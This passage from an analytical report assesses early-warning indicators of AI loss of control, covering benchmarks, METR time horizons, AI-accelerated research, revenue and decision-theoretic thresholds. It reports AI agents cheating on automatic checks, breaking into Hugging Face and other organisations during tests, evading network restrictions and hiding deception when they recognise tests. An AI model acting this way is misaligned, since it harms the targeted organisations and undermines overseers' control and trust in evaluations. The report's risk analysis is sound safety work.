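Warning levels run from 0, when nobody has observed any of these behaviours, to 5, when controls have failed and harm is widespread. Level 1 means the behaviours have appeared only in research. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings about the same indicator. Level 3 requires consistent patterns across different uses. At level 4, incidents are widespread, several indicators appear together, and there is measurable harm.

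The strongest part of the list is its reasoning. Gaining resources and avoiding shutdown would help an AI system achieve almost any goal, so signs of either should stay relevant as the technology changes. Some of the report's evidence is less specific to loss of control. For example, it includes AI systems that write working but insecure code. A fully obedient system could also do this if it were bad at security, so the likelihood ratio for that sign is probably close to 1.

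According to Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, all seven behaviours have already appeared in experiments and in real use. This makes the list credible, but it also means that none of them can be seen for the first time again. In the earlier formula, an event that has already happened has a probability of 100%, so it can't change anyone's estimate. Evidence about how common and how serious the behaviours are could still change an estimate, and the levels are meant to measure both.

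The levels depend on words such as "sporadic" and "widespread", which two observers could easily apply differently. They also rise with the amount of testing and use. If twice as many researchers look for deception, they will probably report more of it, and several findings about one indicator are enough to reach level 2. If ten times as many people use a model that misbehaves once in a million tasks, incidents will grow tenfold even though the model is no more dangerous per task. A rate, such as incidents per million tasks or per thousand standard tests, would avoid much of this problem and be easier to turn into a forecasting question.

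The higher levels of the scale give less warning. Level 5 describes the loss of control itself, and at level 4 people are already suffering harm. The lower levels could give years of warning if the loss of control is gradual, which Tkeshelashvili and colleagues consider most likely. If it is sudden, the level might jump from 2 to 5.

Gaming is the hardest problem for this list because several of its indicators track behavior that models may hide. A drop in reported deception could mean that models have become more honest or that they have become better at avoiding detection. Testers can check which is more likely by planting known cases, such as models trained to deceive, and measuring how many other testers catch. If the catch rate stays high while reports fall, models are probably deceiving less. If nobody measures the catch rate, a low level of reported deception is weak evidence of safety.

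## How well AI indicators have worked so far

### Benchmark scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, so people can forecast the best AI score at the end of a year and then check the forecast. The best evidence on how well this works comes from the 2025 survey described earlier, which was run by a project called AI Digest. It reports in *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* that 421 people took part between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. They forecast five benchmark scores for the end of 2025, the revenue of three AI companies, public concern about technology, and the risk levels that OpenAI would give its own models.

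Epoch AI compared the median forecasts with the results. The last column of the table shows the expected rise divided by the actual rise, so a number below 1 means forecasters expected too little change. On RE-Bench, a score of 0 matches the performance of the code a model starts with, and a score of 1 matches that of human experts.

| Question | At the time | Median forecast | Result | Expected rise ÷ actual rise |
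|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 1.3 |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 0.6 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 0.7 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 0.4 |
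| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | 0.38% | 2% | 0.625% | 6.6 |

The median forecast was close on RE-Bench and FrontierMath but much too low on Cybench. Some people who underestimated the Cybench score hadn't extrapolated from earlier scores. Others thought AI companies would avoid reporting high scores on a hacking test because of the scrutiny this would bring.

The FrontierMath result was partly luck, because two errors happened to cancel. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, a model that raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was about 30 points too low among people who answered before the announcement and about 10 points too high among those who answered afterwards.

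Forecasts of AI's effects were worse. Revenue was almost double the forecast, and public concern rose far less than forecasters expected. Part of the revenue error came from the survey's outdated starting figure. The three companies were earning about $6.4 billion a year by the end of 2024. But even tripling that figure, the high end of the growth rates many forecasters mentioned, would have given only $19.2 billion. Forecasters were also overconfident about revenue. 58% of their 80% confidence intervals contained the true figure, compared with 70% to 87% on the benchmarks.

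The median forecaster gave a 60% chance that OpenAI's risk level would increase for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Epoch AI counts all three increases as having happened, which gives a Brier score of 0.26, about the same as always saying 50%. But in 2025 AI Digest had expected to leave the weapons question unresolved because OpenAI had changed its definitions. Without that question the score improves to 0.14, so whether these forecasts were good depends on how it is graded.

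Benchmarks may be easier to forecast because there is more data to extrapolate. Revenue also depends on what customers will pay, and public concern depends on what else is in the news. Epoch AI points out that a high score on RE-Bench doesn't imply that AI can do AI research, because the benchmark's tasks are self-contained and give quick feedback, while real research involves millions of lines of code. Three quarters of the survey's respondents gave human-level AI more than a 10% chance of having extremely bad results, and they still underestimated revenue.

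A benchmark also stops being useful when the best models get nearly everything right, which can happen within months. When ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, was released in March 2026, the best AI score was below 1%. In September OpenAI announced that its GPT-6 Astra model had scored 99.9%. But Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that the same model scored 62.7% with the benchmark's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test. The higher score came from a harness with special features for OpenAI's models. Someone who had set a threshold of 80% would have had to decide which score counted.

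Faulty questions can make a score misleading well before it reaches 100%. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, chosen because its models often failed them. At least 59.4% of these, or about 82 problems, had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 16% of the benchmark, so a model that solved every problem correctly might score only 84%, below the survey's median forecast of 88%. Epoch AI had estimated the error rate at 5–10% and doubted that faulty questions explained why scores stopped near 80%.

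OpenAI's audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which may explain how models had collectively solved 87% of the set. OpenAI has since audited SWE-bench Pro, a newer programming benchmark. Ideally, auditors would check a benchmark before people use it to set a safety threshold, but they often notice faulty questions only once models have solved most of the sound ones.

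According to thezvi's *AI #197*, OpenAI had proposed a different measure, perplexity, by December 2026. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next word in a text, before developers train it to be an assistant. It changes smoothly and doesn't depend on a pass mark, so it could help people track progress after benchmarks saturate. But its link to harm is even less direct than a benchmark's, since no perplexity value corresponds to being able to break into a computer.

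### Time horizons

METR designed its time horizon to be easier to interpret than a test score. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) describes the method. METR has AI models attempt tasks that skilled people have already completed, then fits a curve to each model's successes and failures. The curve can be written as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where t is the time a person needs, h is the model's 50% time horizon and b measures how quickly the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives 50%. For an 80% success rate, t is h divided by 4^(1/b). Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80% horizon of about 3 hours, so demanding more reliability cut the figure by a factor of five. Neither number means that the model can work unsupervised for that long. They describe how hard the tasks are for people.

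Published doubling times for the horizon range from 89 to 207 days, mainly because the trend lines start in different years. In the January 2026 version of the data, the doubling time was 89 days for models released since 2024, 131 days since 2023 and 196 days since 2019. Progress sped up around 2024, so a fit that includes earlier models gives a longer doubling time.

The choice of window matters a great deal for forecasts. A 12-hour horizon that doubles every 207 days reaches 41 hours after a year, while one that doubles every 89 days reaches 206. The right window depends on whether the cause of the faster growth will last, which statistics alone can't determine. *METR Time Horizons* attributes the faster growth to reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for completing tasks, and predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once this kind of training takes up a sizable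 share of computing power.

Even people who know the data well have underestimated AI progress. On 14 January 2026, when the longest 50% horizon was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra predicted that it would be about 24 hours at the end of the year, with a 20% chance of exceeding 40. In February METR measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and by March Cotra considered her forecast much too low (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026).

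That 12-hour figure was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that METR can find a model's limit only if it has tasks the model can't do, and this model could do some of the hardest ones. METR (2026) had just expanded the suite from 170 tasks to 228, and the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. Within weeks, a progress report by METR (2026) described the expanded suite as nearly saturated. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer. If a model completes three of five, its true success rate on such tasks could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%.

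Because there are so few long tasks, small decisions in the analysis have large effects. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones (METR, 2026).

Cheating, where a model passes a task's automatic check without doing the work, had a far larger effect. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, its estimate was about 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted cheating. The lowest figure must come from counting all cheating as failure, and the highest from counting it as success. At one doubling every four months, the difference between 11 and 270 hours is about a year and a half of progress. Counting cheating as failure seems right for measuring how much useful work a model would do. But a model that cheats might have been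 able to do the task honestly, so the low figure may understate its ability.

METR introduced a new set of tasks on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing the news site The Information, that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. That is about a tenfold increase each year, so the predicted slowdown had not yet appeared. A working week is close to the top of the range Cotra gave in January, although she was forecasting results on the old tasks.

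The new suite includes tasks that require judgement, and models did much worse on these. In one, they had to design new AI tests for METR. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This is a problem for anyone who uses the horizon to predict when AI could run research projects alone, because choosing what to study requires judgement.

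Data from inside AI companies suggests a similar gap. Naam estimates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Horizons extrapolated from METR's data are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. One reason is that METR times people who are skilled but new to the task, and METR thought that someone familiar with it might be up to ten times as fast. A tenfold difference would leave a factor of three or four to be explained by messier tasks, unclear instructions and other differences.

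Naam also argues that real-world horizons are growing slowly, but how fast they grow depends on the success rate used to measure them. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reported how often agents completed research tasks alone. Between March and October 2026, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's formula to these figures gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 15 minutes in October, a doubling every five months. But the 80% horizon rises only from about 13 to 16 minutes, which would be a doubling every year and a half. Two task lengths are too few for a reliable fit, and the 80% figures are extrapolated to tasks much shorter than either. Still, it is quite possible that agents are getting better at long tasks much faster than they are becoming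 dependable on short ones.

The success rate that matters more depends on the danger. A company that wants to hand over its research to AI agents needs them to be reliable, but a criminal who can try the same attack a hundred times may need only a low success rate. For that kind of attack, a time horizon measured at 80% success could make AI look safer than it is.

### Biology tests and a trial with novices

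AI models do well on written tests of biological knowledge. Safety teams treat high scores as a warning that models could help untrained people make dangerous pathogens. This assumes that a model that can answer questions about laboratory work can also help a novice do it.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) tested this assumption directly. In the summer of 2025, researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory tasks that resemble the steps of producing a virus, with either AI models or only the internet to help them. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the whole procedure, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group.

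These percentages represent only 4 people out of 77 and 5 out of 76. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 9 percentage points worse with AI to 6 points better. If AI had doubled the completion rate, a trial of this size would have produced a statistically significant result less than a third of the time. So the trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 didn't turn most novices into competent virologists, but weak evidence that they didn't help at all.

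The results for individual tasks looked better for AI. People using it succeeded more often on four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. After seeing the data, the researchers combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI help made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both a moderate reduction and a large improvement. Small gains could also multiply across steps. If a procedure had five independent steps and AI made success at each 1.4 times as likely, the whole procedure would be about five times as likely to succeed.

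Written tests therefore seem to overstate how much a model helps people in the laboratory. They may still be useful as an early sign, since a model that can't answer basic questions is unlikely to help much, and scores can rise well before novices benefit. But a high score should usually lead to a trial with people before anyone concludes that novices can now do the work.

Epoch AI concludes that forecasters in the 2025 survey underestimated how much AI could help non-experts create biological and other weapons, citing OpenAI's decision to raise its risk level. But a company may raise a level as a precaution, and the only randomised laboratory trial found no clear benefit from models available in mid-2025. Later models may have been more helpful. By October 2026 nobody appeared to have published a similar trial of 2026 models, so the indicator most closely tied to this kind of harm was more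 than a year out of date.

### AI doing AI research

If AI speeds up AI research, better models could arrive faster than people can check them. AI companies now publish several measures of this, but the measures differ widely even within one company. These are figures for Anthropic:

| Measure | Increase |
|---|---|
| Staff's own estimates of how much more productive they are with AI | about 12 times |
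| Code each engineer adds per day, compared with 2024 | 8 times |
| Rate of improvement in its models' benchmark scores since October 2025, compared with before | 1.9 times |
| The same comparison using models from all developers | 1.4 times |

The first figure, reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, comes partly from informal polls on Slack. METR considers such polls very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). People put little effort into answering and may be wrong about themselves. In METR's earlier trial, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. METR (2026) also criticised Anthropic for relying on a similar staff survey in its February risk report. Anthropic warns that the eightfold increase in code almost certainly overstates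 the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

A large gain for individuals can also be compatible with a small gain for the company. If AI speeds up a share s of the work by a factor of k, the speed of the whole rises by a factor of

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k).

If half the work gets done twelve times as fast, the whole job gets done only 1.8 times as fast, because the other half takes as long as before. A coding assistant may not shorten the wait for experiments to run, for example.

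Anthropic has also used its own models to rate how much of its research Claude "leads". The share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. OpenAI reports the success rates described above, and it has surveyed its researchers about what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff. The two companies' measures are not directly comparable, because Anthropic's tracks how much of the work Claude leads, while OpenAI's track how often agents finish tasks and how much researchers value them.

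Averages also hide large differences between types of task. OpenAI's agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running models. If the harder types of work delay everything else, a rising average could have little effect on the pace of research.

Until the autumn of 2026, AI use was heavy by these measures, but the pace of progress had changed more modestly. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's public risk report in August described a significant speed-up, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Doubling the pace is an important threshold for Anthropic, which plans to have stronger security and monitoring in place by the time AI lets it make two years of progress in one (Rodriguez, *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*).

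The first outside evidence of a doubling came in November from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), described earlier. Its main public evidence is the benchmark comparison in the table. The comparison uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and includes models that Anthropic hasn't released. METR's figure of 1.9 has a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The chance that the true figure is above 2 is therefore close to half, so the measure can't show whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold.

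The result also depends on the method of analysis, and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR acknowledges that its index covers tasks that are easy to check and that growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Naam notes that Anthropic was behind its competitors in that period, and catching up can look like acceleration.

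Even if the pace has doubled, AI may not be the main reason. METR guesses that about 80% of the current acceleration comes from AI, and is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause it. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whose analysis Naam summarises, find that increased spending and other inputs appear to explain much of it. Outsiders will find this hard to settle because Anthropic has redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80% estimate. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said that publishing the evidence could have given other developers a roadmap for going faster, which is a reasonable concern (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

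The delay also matters. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The review appeared four months later, in November. If the pace of progress really had doubled by July, the public learned of it after the equivalent of eight months of progress at the old pace.

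The report still changed some people's minds, as an indicator should if it adds new information. thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's own team hadn't expected substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Cotra, although more worried herself, told Mother Jones that the debate most urgently needs more and better concrete evidence.

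### Revenue

Revenue is harder to inflate than a benchmark score because customers have to pay, and it should show whether AI is useful outside tests. Todd finds in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026.

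Part of this acceleration would have happened even if neither company had sped up. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the combined growth rate rose as Anthropic became a larger part of the total. For instance, if one company earns $9 billion and triples it each year while another earns $1 billion and multiplies it by ten, their total grows 3.7-fold in the first year and 4.9-fold in the second.

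Revenue is probably a better sign of how much money companies will have for future models than of how dangerous today's models are. A harmless customer-service system may earn more than a system that can find security flaws.

### The intrusions of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. METR investigated and found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents joined the attack. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April. Indicators of loss of control should help people anticipate events like these, even though they were not catastrophes.

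Several published indicators had moved beforehand. The best score on Cybench rose from 35% to 82% during 2025, 20 points more than forecasters expected. The time horizons METR measured grew from about five hours to at least 16 hours between January and May 2026. OpenAI had treated a model as high-risk for cybersecurity since February. Experiments had also shown models deceiving people and acquiring resources without permission, both on the Institute for Security and Technology's list of warning signs.

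Counting all of these as successful warnings would be generous. Measures of ability had been rising for years, so they would have risen before an incident in any month. Nobody had published a rule that, for example, a Cybench score of 80% meant intrusions were likely within six months. Without such a rule, we can't count false alarms, and the likelihood ratio is unknown.

Cheating on tests was probably the most specific sign of the attack on Hugging Face. METR's investigation concluded that the agents seemed to attack mainly to understand how the test's scoring worked. A model that tricks an automatic check is also pursuing a score in a way its developers didn't intend, though on a much smaller scale. In June, weeks before the attack, METR found so much cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol that the model's time horizon was almost impossible to state. But cheating had been common in tests for some time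 without leading to a break-in, so its false-alarm rate would have been high. Behavioural signs like this are even less informative when models recognise that they are being tested.

The missing indicator was the quality of containment. Gebru and Bender, in *「超知能」近づく？*, argue that the hacking incidents were essentially failures of security, and that talk of rogue models shifts responsibility from companies to their products. Weak security helps explain how the agents were able to attack, though not why they did. An intrusion needs an agent that is able to break in, a reason for it to try, and a way out of the test environment. Benchmarks measure the first and behavioural tests the second, but companies published little that would have let outsiders judge the third, such as how often their own security staff could escape from the test environment. The harm also happened during the tests, so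 more testing of dangerous abilities can itself increase the risk if containment is poor.

Incidents can be indicators too, but only after people discover and report them. OpenAI did not identify its own agents as the likely attackers until 20 July, a week after the break-in ended. Anthropic disclosed its incidents more than three months after the first may have occurred. The July attack was a good warning of further incidents of the same kind, since another OpenAI agent evaded network restrictions in September. It is less clear how much the attack should raise estimates of the probability of a permanent loss of control, because OpenAI and Anthropic stopped these incidents and tightened their controls.

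The ratings below are judgements based on this record. Lead time is how far ahead of a serious harm an indicator could give a clear signal, and link to harm is how closely its readings relate to that harm.

| Indicator | Lead time | Link to harm | Known failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | Months to years, until models saturate the test | Weak for general tests, moderate for hacking tests | Faulty questions, training on test problems, scores that depend on the harness |
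| Time horizons | Months to years | Moderate | Few long tasks, cheating, poor match with real work and judgement |
| Written biology tests | Possibly years | Weak to moderate | High scores without a clear benefit to novices in the 2025 trial |
| Laboratory trials with novices | Short, because results arrive late | Strong | Small samples, outdated models |
| Company measures of AI research | Months to years | Moderate | Self-reporting, different definitions, evidence withheld from the public |
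| Revenue | Months to years | Weak | Forecasts far too low, growth that partly reflects a changing mix of companies |
| Behaviour in tests | Uncertain, perhaps weeks in 2026 | Strong if the behaviour also occurs in real use | Models that recognise tests, unknown false-alarm rate |
| Incidents | None for the incident itself, unknown for worse ones | Strong for similar incidents, uncertain for catastrophe | Late discovery and disclosure, counts that rise with use |

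## How the costs of errors should decide what to rely on

Some indicators in that table tend to give false alarms, and others tend to warn too late. To choose between them, a funder or safety team has to decide how bad each kind of mistake would be.

### When a probability is high enough to act on

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to delay a model that might help criminals carry out a major cyberattack. If it delays the model and there was no danger, the delay is a false alarm, with cost C. If it releases the model and the attack happens, the decision is a miss. The net loss from a miss, L, is the damage the delay would have prevented minus the cost of the delay.

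If the probability of the attack is p, the expected cost of delaying is (1 − p)C and the expected cost of going ahead is pL. Delaying is better when pL is greater than (1 − p)C, which rearranges to

p > C / (C + L).

So the threshold depends only on L/C, the ratio of the harm from a miss to the harm from a false alarm. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the developer should act when the probability is above 50%. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, it should act above 10%, and if a miss is 99 times as bad, above 1%.

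In the earlier umbrella example, the umbrella costs $5 whether or not it rains and getting wet costs $50, so the net loss is $45 and the threshold is 5/(5 + 45), or 10%. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, write the threshold as C/L because their L is the full loss, which here is $50. Both versions give 10%, but using the $45 net loss as L in C/L would wrongly give about 11%.

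Under the same rule, a disagreement between forecasters matters only when the threshold for acting falls between their estimates. The tournament's superforecasters put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, and the specialists put it at 3%. For a measure that would prevent extinction, the threshold falls between those two numbers only if a miss is between about 32 and 262 times as bad as a false alarm. Below 32, neither estimate is high enough to justify the measure, and above 262 both are, so in either case a funder doesn't need to decide which group is right.

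It can be hard to find a probability to put into the rule. Jackson and colleagues note that most analysis of catastrophic AI risk is still qualitative, which makes it difficult to use for setting thresholds or comparing policies. But a rough range is often enough. A team that thinks a risk is between 1% and 9% should act if its threshold is 0.5%, because the whole range is above that, but it needs better information if its threshold is 4%.

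### Choosing between two sources

Error costs also affect which source to consult. Take two invented sources and a danger that is real in 5% of cases.

| | Source A | Source B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of real events caught | 90% | 60% |
| False-alarm rate | 30% | 5% |
| Probability of the event after an alarm | 14% | 39% |
| Probability of the event after no alarm | 0.7% | 2.2% |

Of 100 cases, 5 are real events. On average, A catches 4.5 of them and gives 28.5 false alarms, so 14% of its 33 alarms are correct. B catches 3 and gives 4.75 false alarms, so 39% of its alarms are correct. Most people would probably call B the more reliable source.

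A false alarm counts as 1 unit of cost. The table shows the total cost of four policies over 100 cases, depending on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm.

| Cost of a miss | Never act | Follow B | Follow A | Always act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 6.75 | 29 | 95 |
| 5 | 25 | 14.75 | 31 | 95 |
| 10 | 50 | 24.75 | 33.5 | 95 |
| 50 | 250 | 104.75 | 53.5 | 95 |
| 200 | 1,000 | 404.75 | 128.5 | 95 |

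If a miss is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a false alarm, the team does best to ignore both sources. B is the better source when the ratio is between 1.6 and about 16, and A is better from 16 to 133. Above 133, the team should act without waiting for either, because even when A gives no alarm, the remaining 0.7% risk is above the threshold for acting.

When a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the team should act if the risk is above about 2%. The risk is 2.2% even when B gives no alarm, so always acting is better than following B. B is therefore useless for this decision, even though its alarms are right nearly three times as often as A's.

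These limits depend on the base rate. If the danger were real in only 1% of cases, all three would be about five times higher, so A would become the better source only when a miss was more than 82 times as bad as a false alarm. Two people who agree about how bad each error is and how well each source performs can still reasonably choose different sources if they disagree about how common the danger is.

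A team that can afford both sources can use them together. If their errors are unrelated, the probability of the event is 65% when both give an alarm, 8% when only B does, 6% when only A does and 0.3% when neither does. When a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the team should act if either source gives an alarm, which leads to a loss of about 42 units instead of 53.5 for relying on A alone. When a miss is only five times as bad, the team should act only if both sources give an alarm.

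### Why the better-scored forecaster can be less useful

The same thing can happen with forecasters. Suppose 5 of 100 cases turn out to be real events. Greta forecasts 2% for every case. Hassan forecasts 35% for 30 cases, including all 5 events, and 1% for the other 70. Greta has the better Brier score, 0.048 to Hassan's 0.052.

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the probability threshold for acting is 10%. Someone who follows Greta never acts and misses all five events, which is as bad as 45 false alarms. Someone who follows Hassan acts 30 times and gets 25 false alarms but no misses.

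Hassan's problem is calibration. Of the 30 cases he put at 35%, only 5 (17%) were real events. The Brier score penalises him heavily for this, but a decision with a 10% threshold would be the same at 17% as at 35%. Greta's forecasts are closer to the base rate, but they don't show which cases are dangerous.

Such reversals have a general explanation. *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors* (Schervish, 1989) showed that one method of comparing forecasters includes all proper scores and all simple choices between two actions as special cases. In effect, a proper score averages how well a forecaster would serve people with different thresholds. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues, 2015) gives the formula. For a threshold c, the forecaster receives a penalty of c for every false alarm and 1 − c for every miss. The Brier score is twice the average of these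 penalties over all thresholds from 0 to 1, with equal weight on each.

The Brier score weights every decision threshold equally, which is a strong assumption about costs. Half the weight is on thresholds above 50%, where a false alarm is worse than a miss. Only 1% is on thresholds below 1%, where a miss is at least 99 times as bad as a false alarm. Many decisions about catastrophic risk have thresholds below 1%, so a good Brier score is little evidence that a forecaster would help with them.

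The logarithmic score gives the same weight to error-cost ratios between 1 and 10 as to those between 10 and 100, so rare but costly events count for more. Hassan does better on it, scoring 0.167 to Greta's 0.215 (lower is better here too). But it also gives weight to ratios in the millions, which few decisions involve.

Flores and colleagues suggest averaging only over thresholds that people might plausibly use. If a safety team thinks a miss is 9 to 99 times as bad as a false alarm, it can average over thresholds from 1% to 10%. On that measure, relying on Hassan's forecasts does about a third as much harm as relying on Greta's. This seems the best approach for a team that knows roughly how bad each kind of error would be, provided it chooses the range before seeing whose forecasts did well.

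Another option is to plot the average charge at every threshold, which Ehm and colleagues call a Murphy diagram. If one forecaster's curve is lower at every threshold, that forecaster is better whatever the costs. If the curves cross, which forecaster is better depends on the costs. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) gives an example from real forecasts of solar flares, where the choice between two forecasting methods depends on how much weight a score gives to each threshold.

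Many researchers use a cruder measure, accuracy, which is the share of cases classified correctly. It treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. Flores and colleagues had a language model check which measures 2,610 papers from three machine learning conferences in 2024 used. At two of the conferences, more than half the papers reported accuracy. With a 50% cut-off, Greta and Hassan are both 95% accurate, because neither ever predicts an event.

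### Judging people only on disasters

Judging forecasters only by whether they predicted the disasters that happened is a mistake, even when missing a disaster would be very harmful. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) show why in *Forecaster's Dilemma*. They simulated 10,000 outcomes, each the sum of a predictable part and random noise. A perfect forecaster predicted the predictable part exactly. An extremist had the same information but deliberately added 2.5 standard deviations of the outcomes to every forecast.

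| Average squared error | All outcomes | Largest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect forecaster | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

Across all outcomes, the extremist's error was ten times as large. But the extremist did better on the most extreme 5%, because extreme outcomes usually include a lot of unpredictable upward noise. If people check forecasts only after disasters, forecasters gain by always predicting disaster.

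Predicting a disaster, or failing to warn of one, can affect an expert's career. The media celebrated economists who had predicted the financial crisis of 2007–08. After an earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila in 2009, an Italian court sentenced six scientists and an official to six years in prison for failing to warn the public. The scientists were acquitted in 2015, but a scientist who remembers the trial still has a good reason to exaggerate the next risk.

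Yes-or-no forecasts have the same problem. Suppose Ivo says 90% in all of the 100 cases above. On the five real events, his Brier score is 0.01, compared with 0.42 for Hassan and 0.96 for Greta. Over all 100 cases, his score is 0.77, far worse than Hassan's or Greta's over the same cases.

The opposite mistake is more tempting for AI extinction, because it hasn't happened. If we judge forecasters only on years without a disaster, a forecast of 0% will always score best.

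Tichy (2023), in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, recommends grouping cases by the forecast instead of the outcome. To check someone's 10% forecasts, an evaluator would collect all of them and see whether about 10% of the events happened. Grouping by outcome makes even a perfect forecaster look biased. In Tichy's supermarket example, every product that sold nothing on a given day had a forecast above zero, so all those forecasts look too high. Lerch and colleagues say that people who care most about extreme events can use scores that give those events more weight, as long as they score all the cases.

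The earlier comparison of superforecasters and AI specialists has a mild form of this problem, since its Olympiad question counted only because an AI won gold.

### Early warnings of financial crises

Economists have worked on a similar problem for decades. Financial crises are rare and expensive. Governments can try to prevent them, for example by making banks hold more capital, but this is costly if no crisis was coming. Unlike AI researchers, economists can test their warnings on dozens of past crises.

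In 1999 Graciela Kaminsky and Carmen Reinhart popularised the signalling approach, which raises an alarm when a single indicator passes a threshold. They judged indicators by the noise-to-signal ratio, the false-alarm rate divided by the share of crises caught, where lower is better. Sarlin and von Schweinitz (2017) argue in *Optimizing policymakers' loss functions in crisis prediction* that when crises are rare, this measure favours extreme thresholds that miss many of them. Source A above has a ratio of 0.33 and source B has 0.08. An indicator that caught only 5% of crises but had a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would have a ratio of 0.02 and rank best. The noise-to-signal ratio is the reciprocal of an alarm's likelihood ratio, so someone who chooses AI indicators by likelihood ratio alone could make the same mistake.

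Alessi and Detken (2011), in *Quasi real time early warning indicators for costly asset price boom/bust cycles*, brought in the policymaker's preferences. They ranked indicators for 18 rich countries by a loss function,

θ × (share of crises missed) + (1 − θ) × (false-alarm rate),

where θ is between 0 and 1 and is higher for policymakers who worry more about missing a crisis. The indicators were useful, Alessi and Detken found, as long as policymakers didn't mind one kind of error much more than the other. That is discouraging for AI risk, where many people think a miss would be hundreds of times worse.

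θ is easy to misread because the formula combines error rates and ignores how rare crises are. Setting θ at 0.5 gives the two rates equal weight, which is different from minding both errors equally. If only 5% of cases are crises, there are 19 chances to give a false alarm for every chance to miss a crisis, so equal weight on the rates treats one missed crisis as 19 times as bad as one false alarm.

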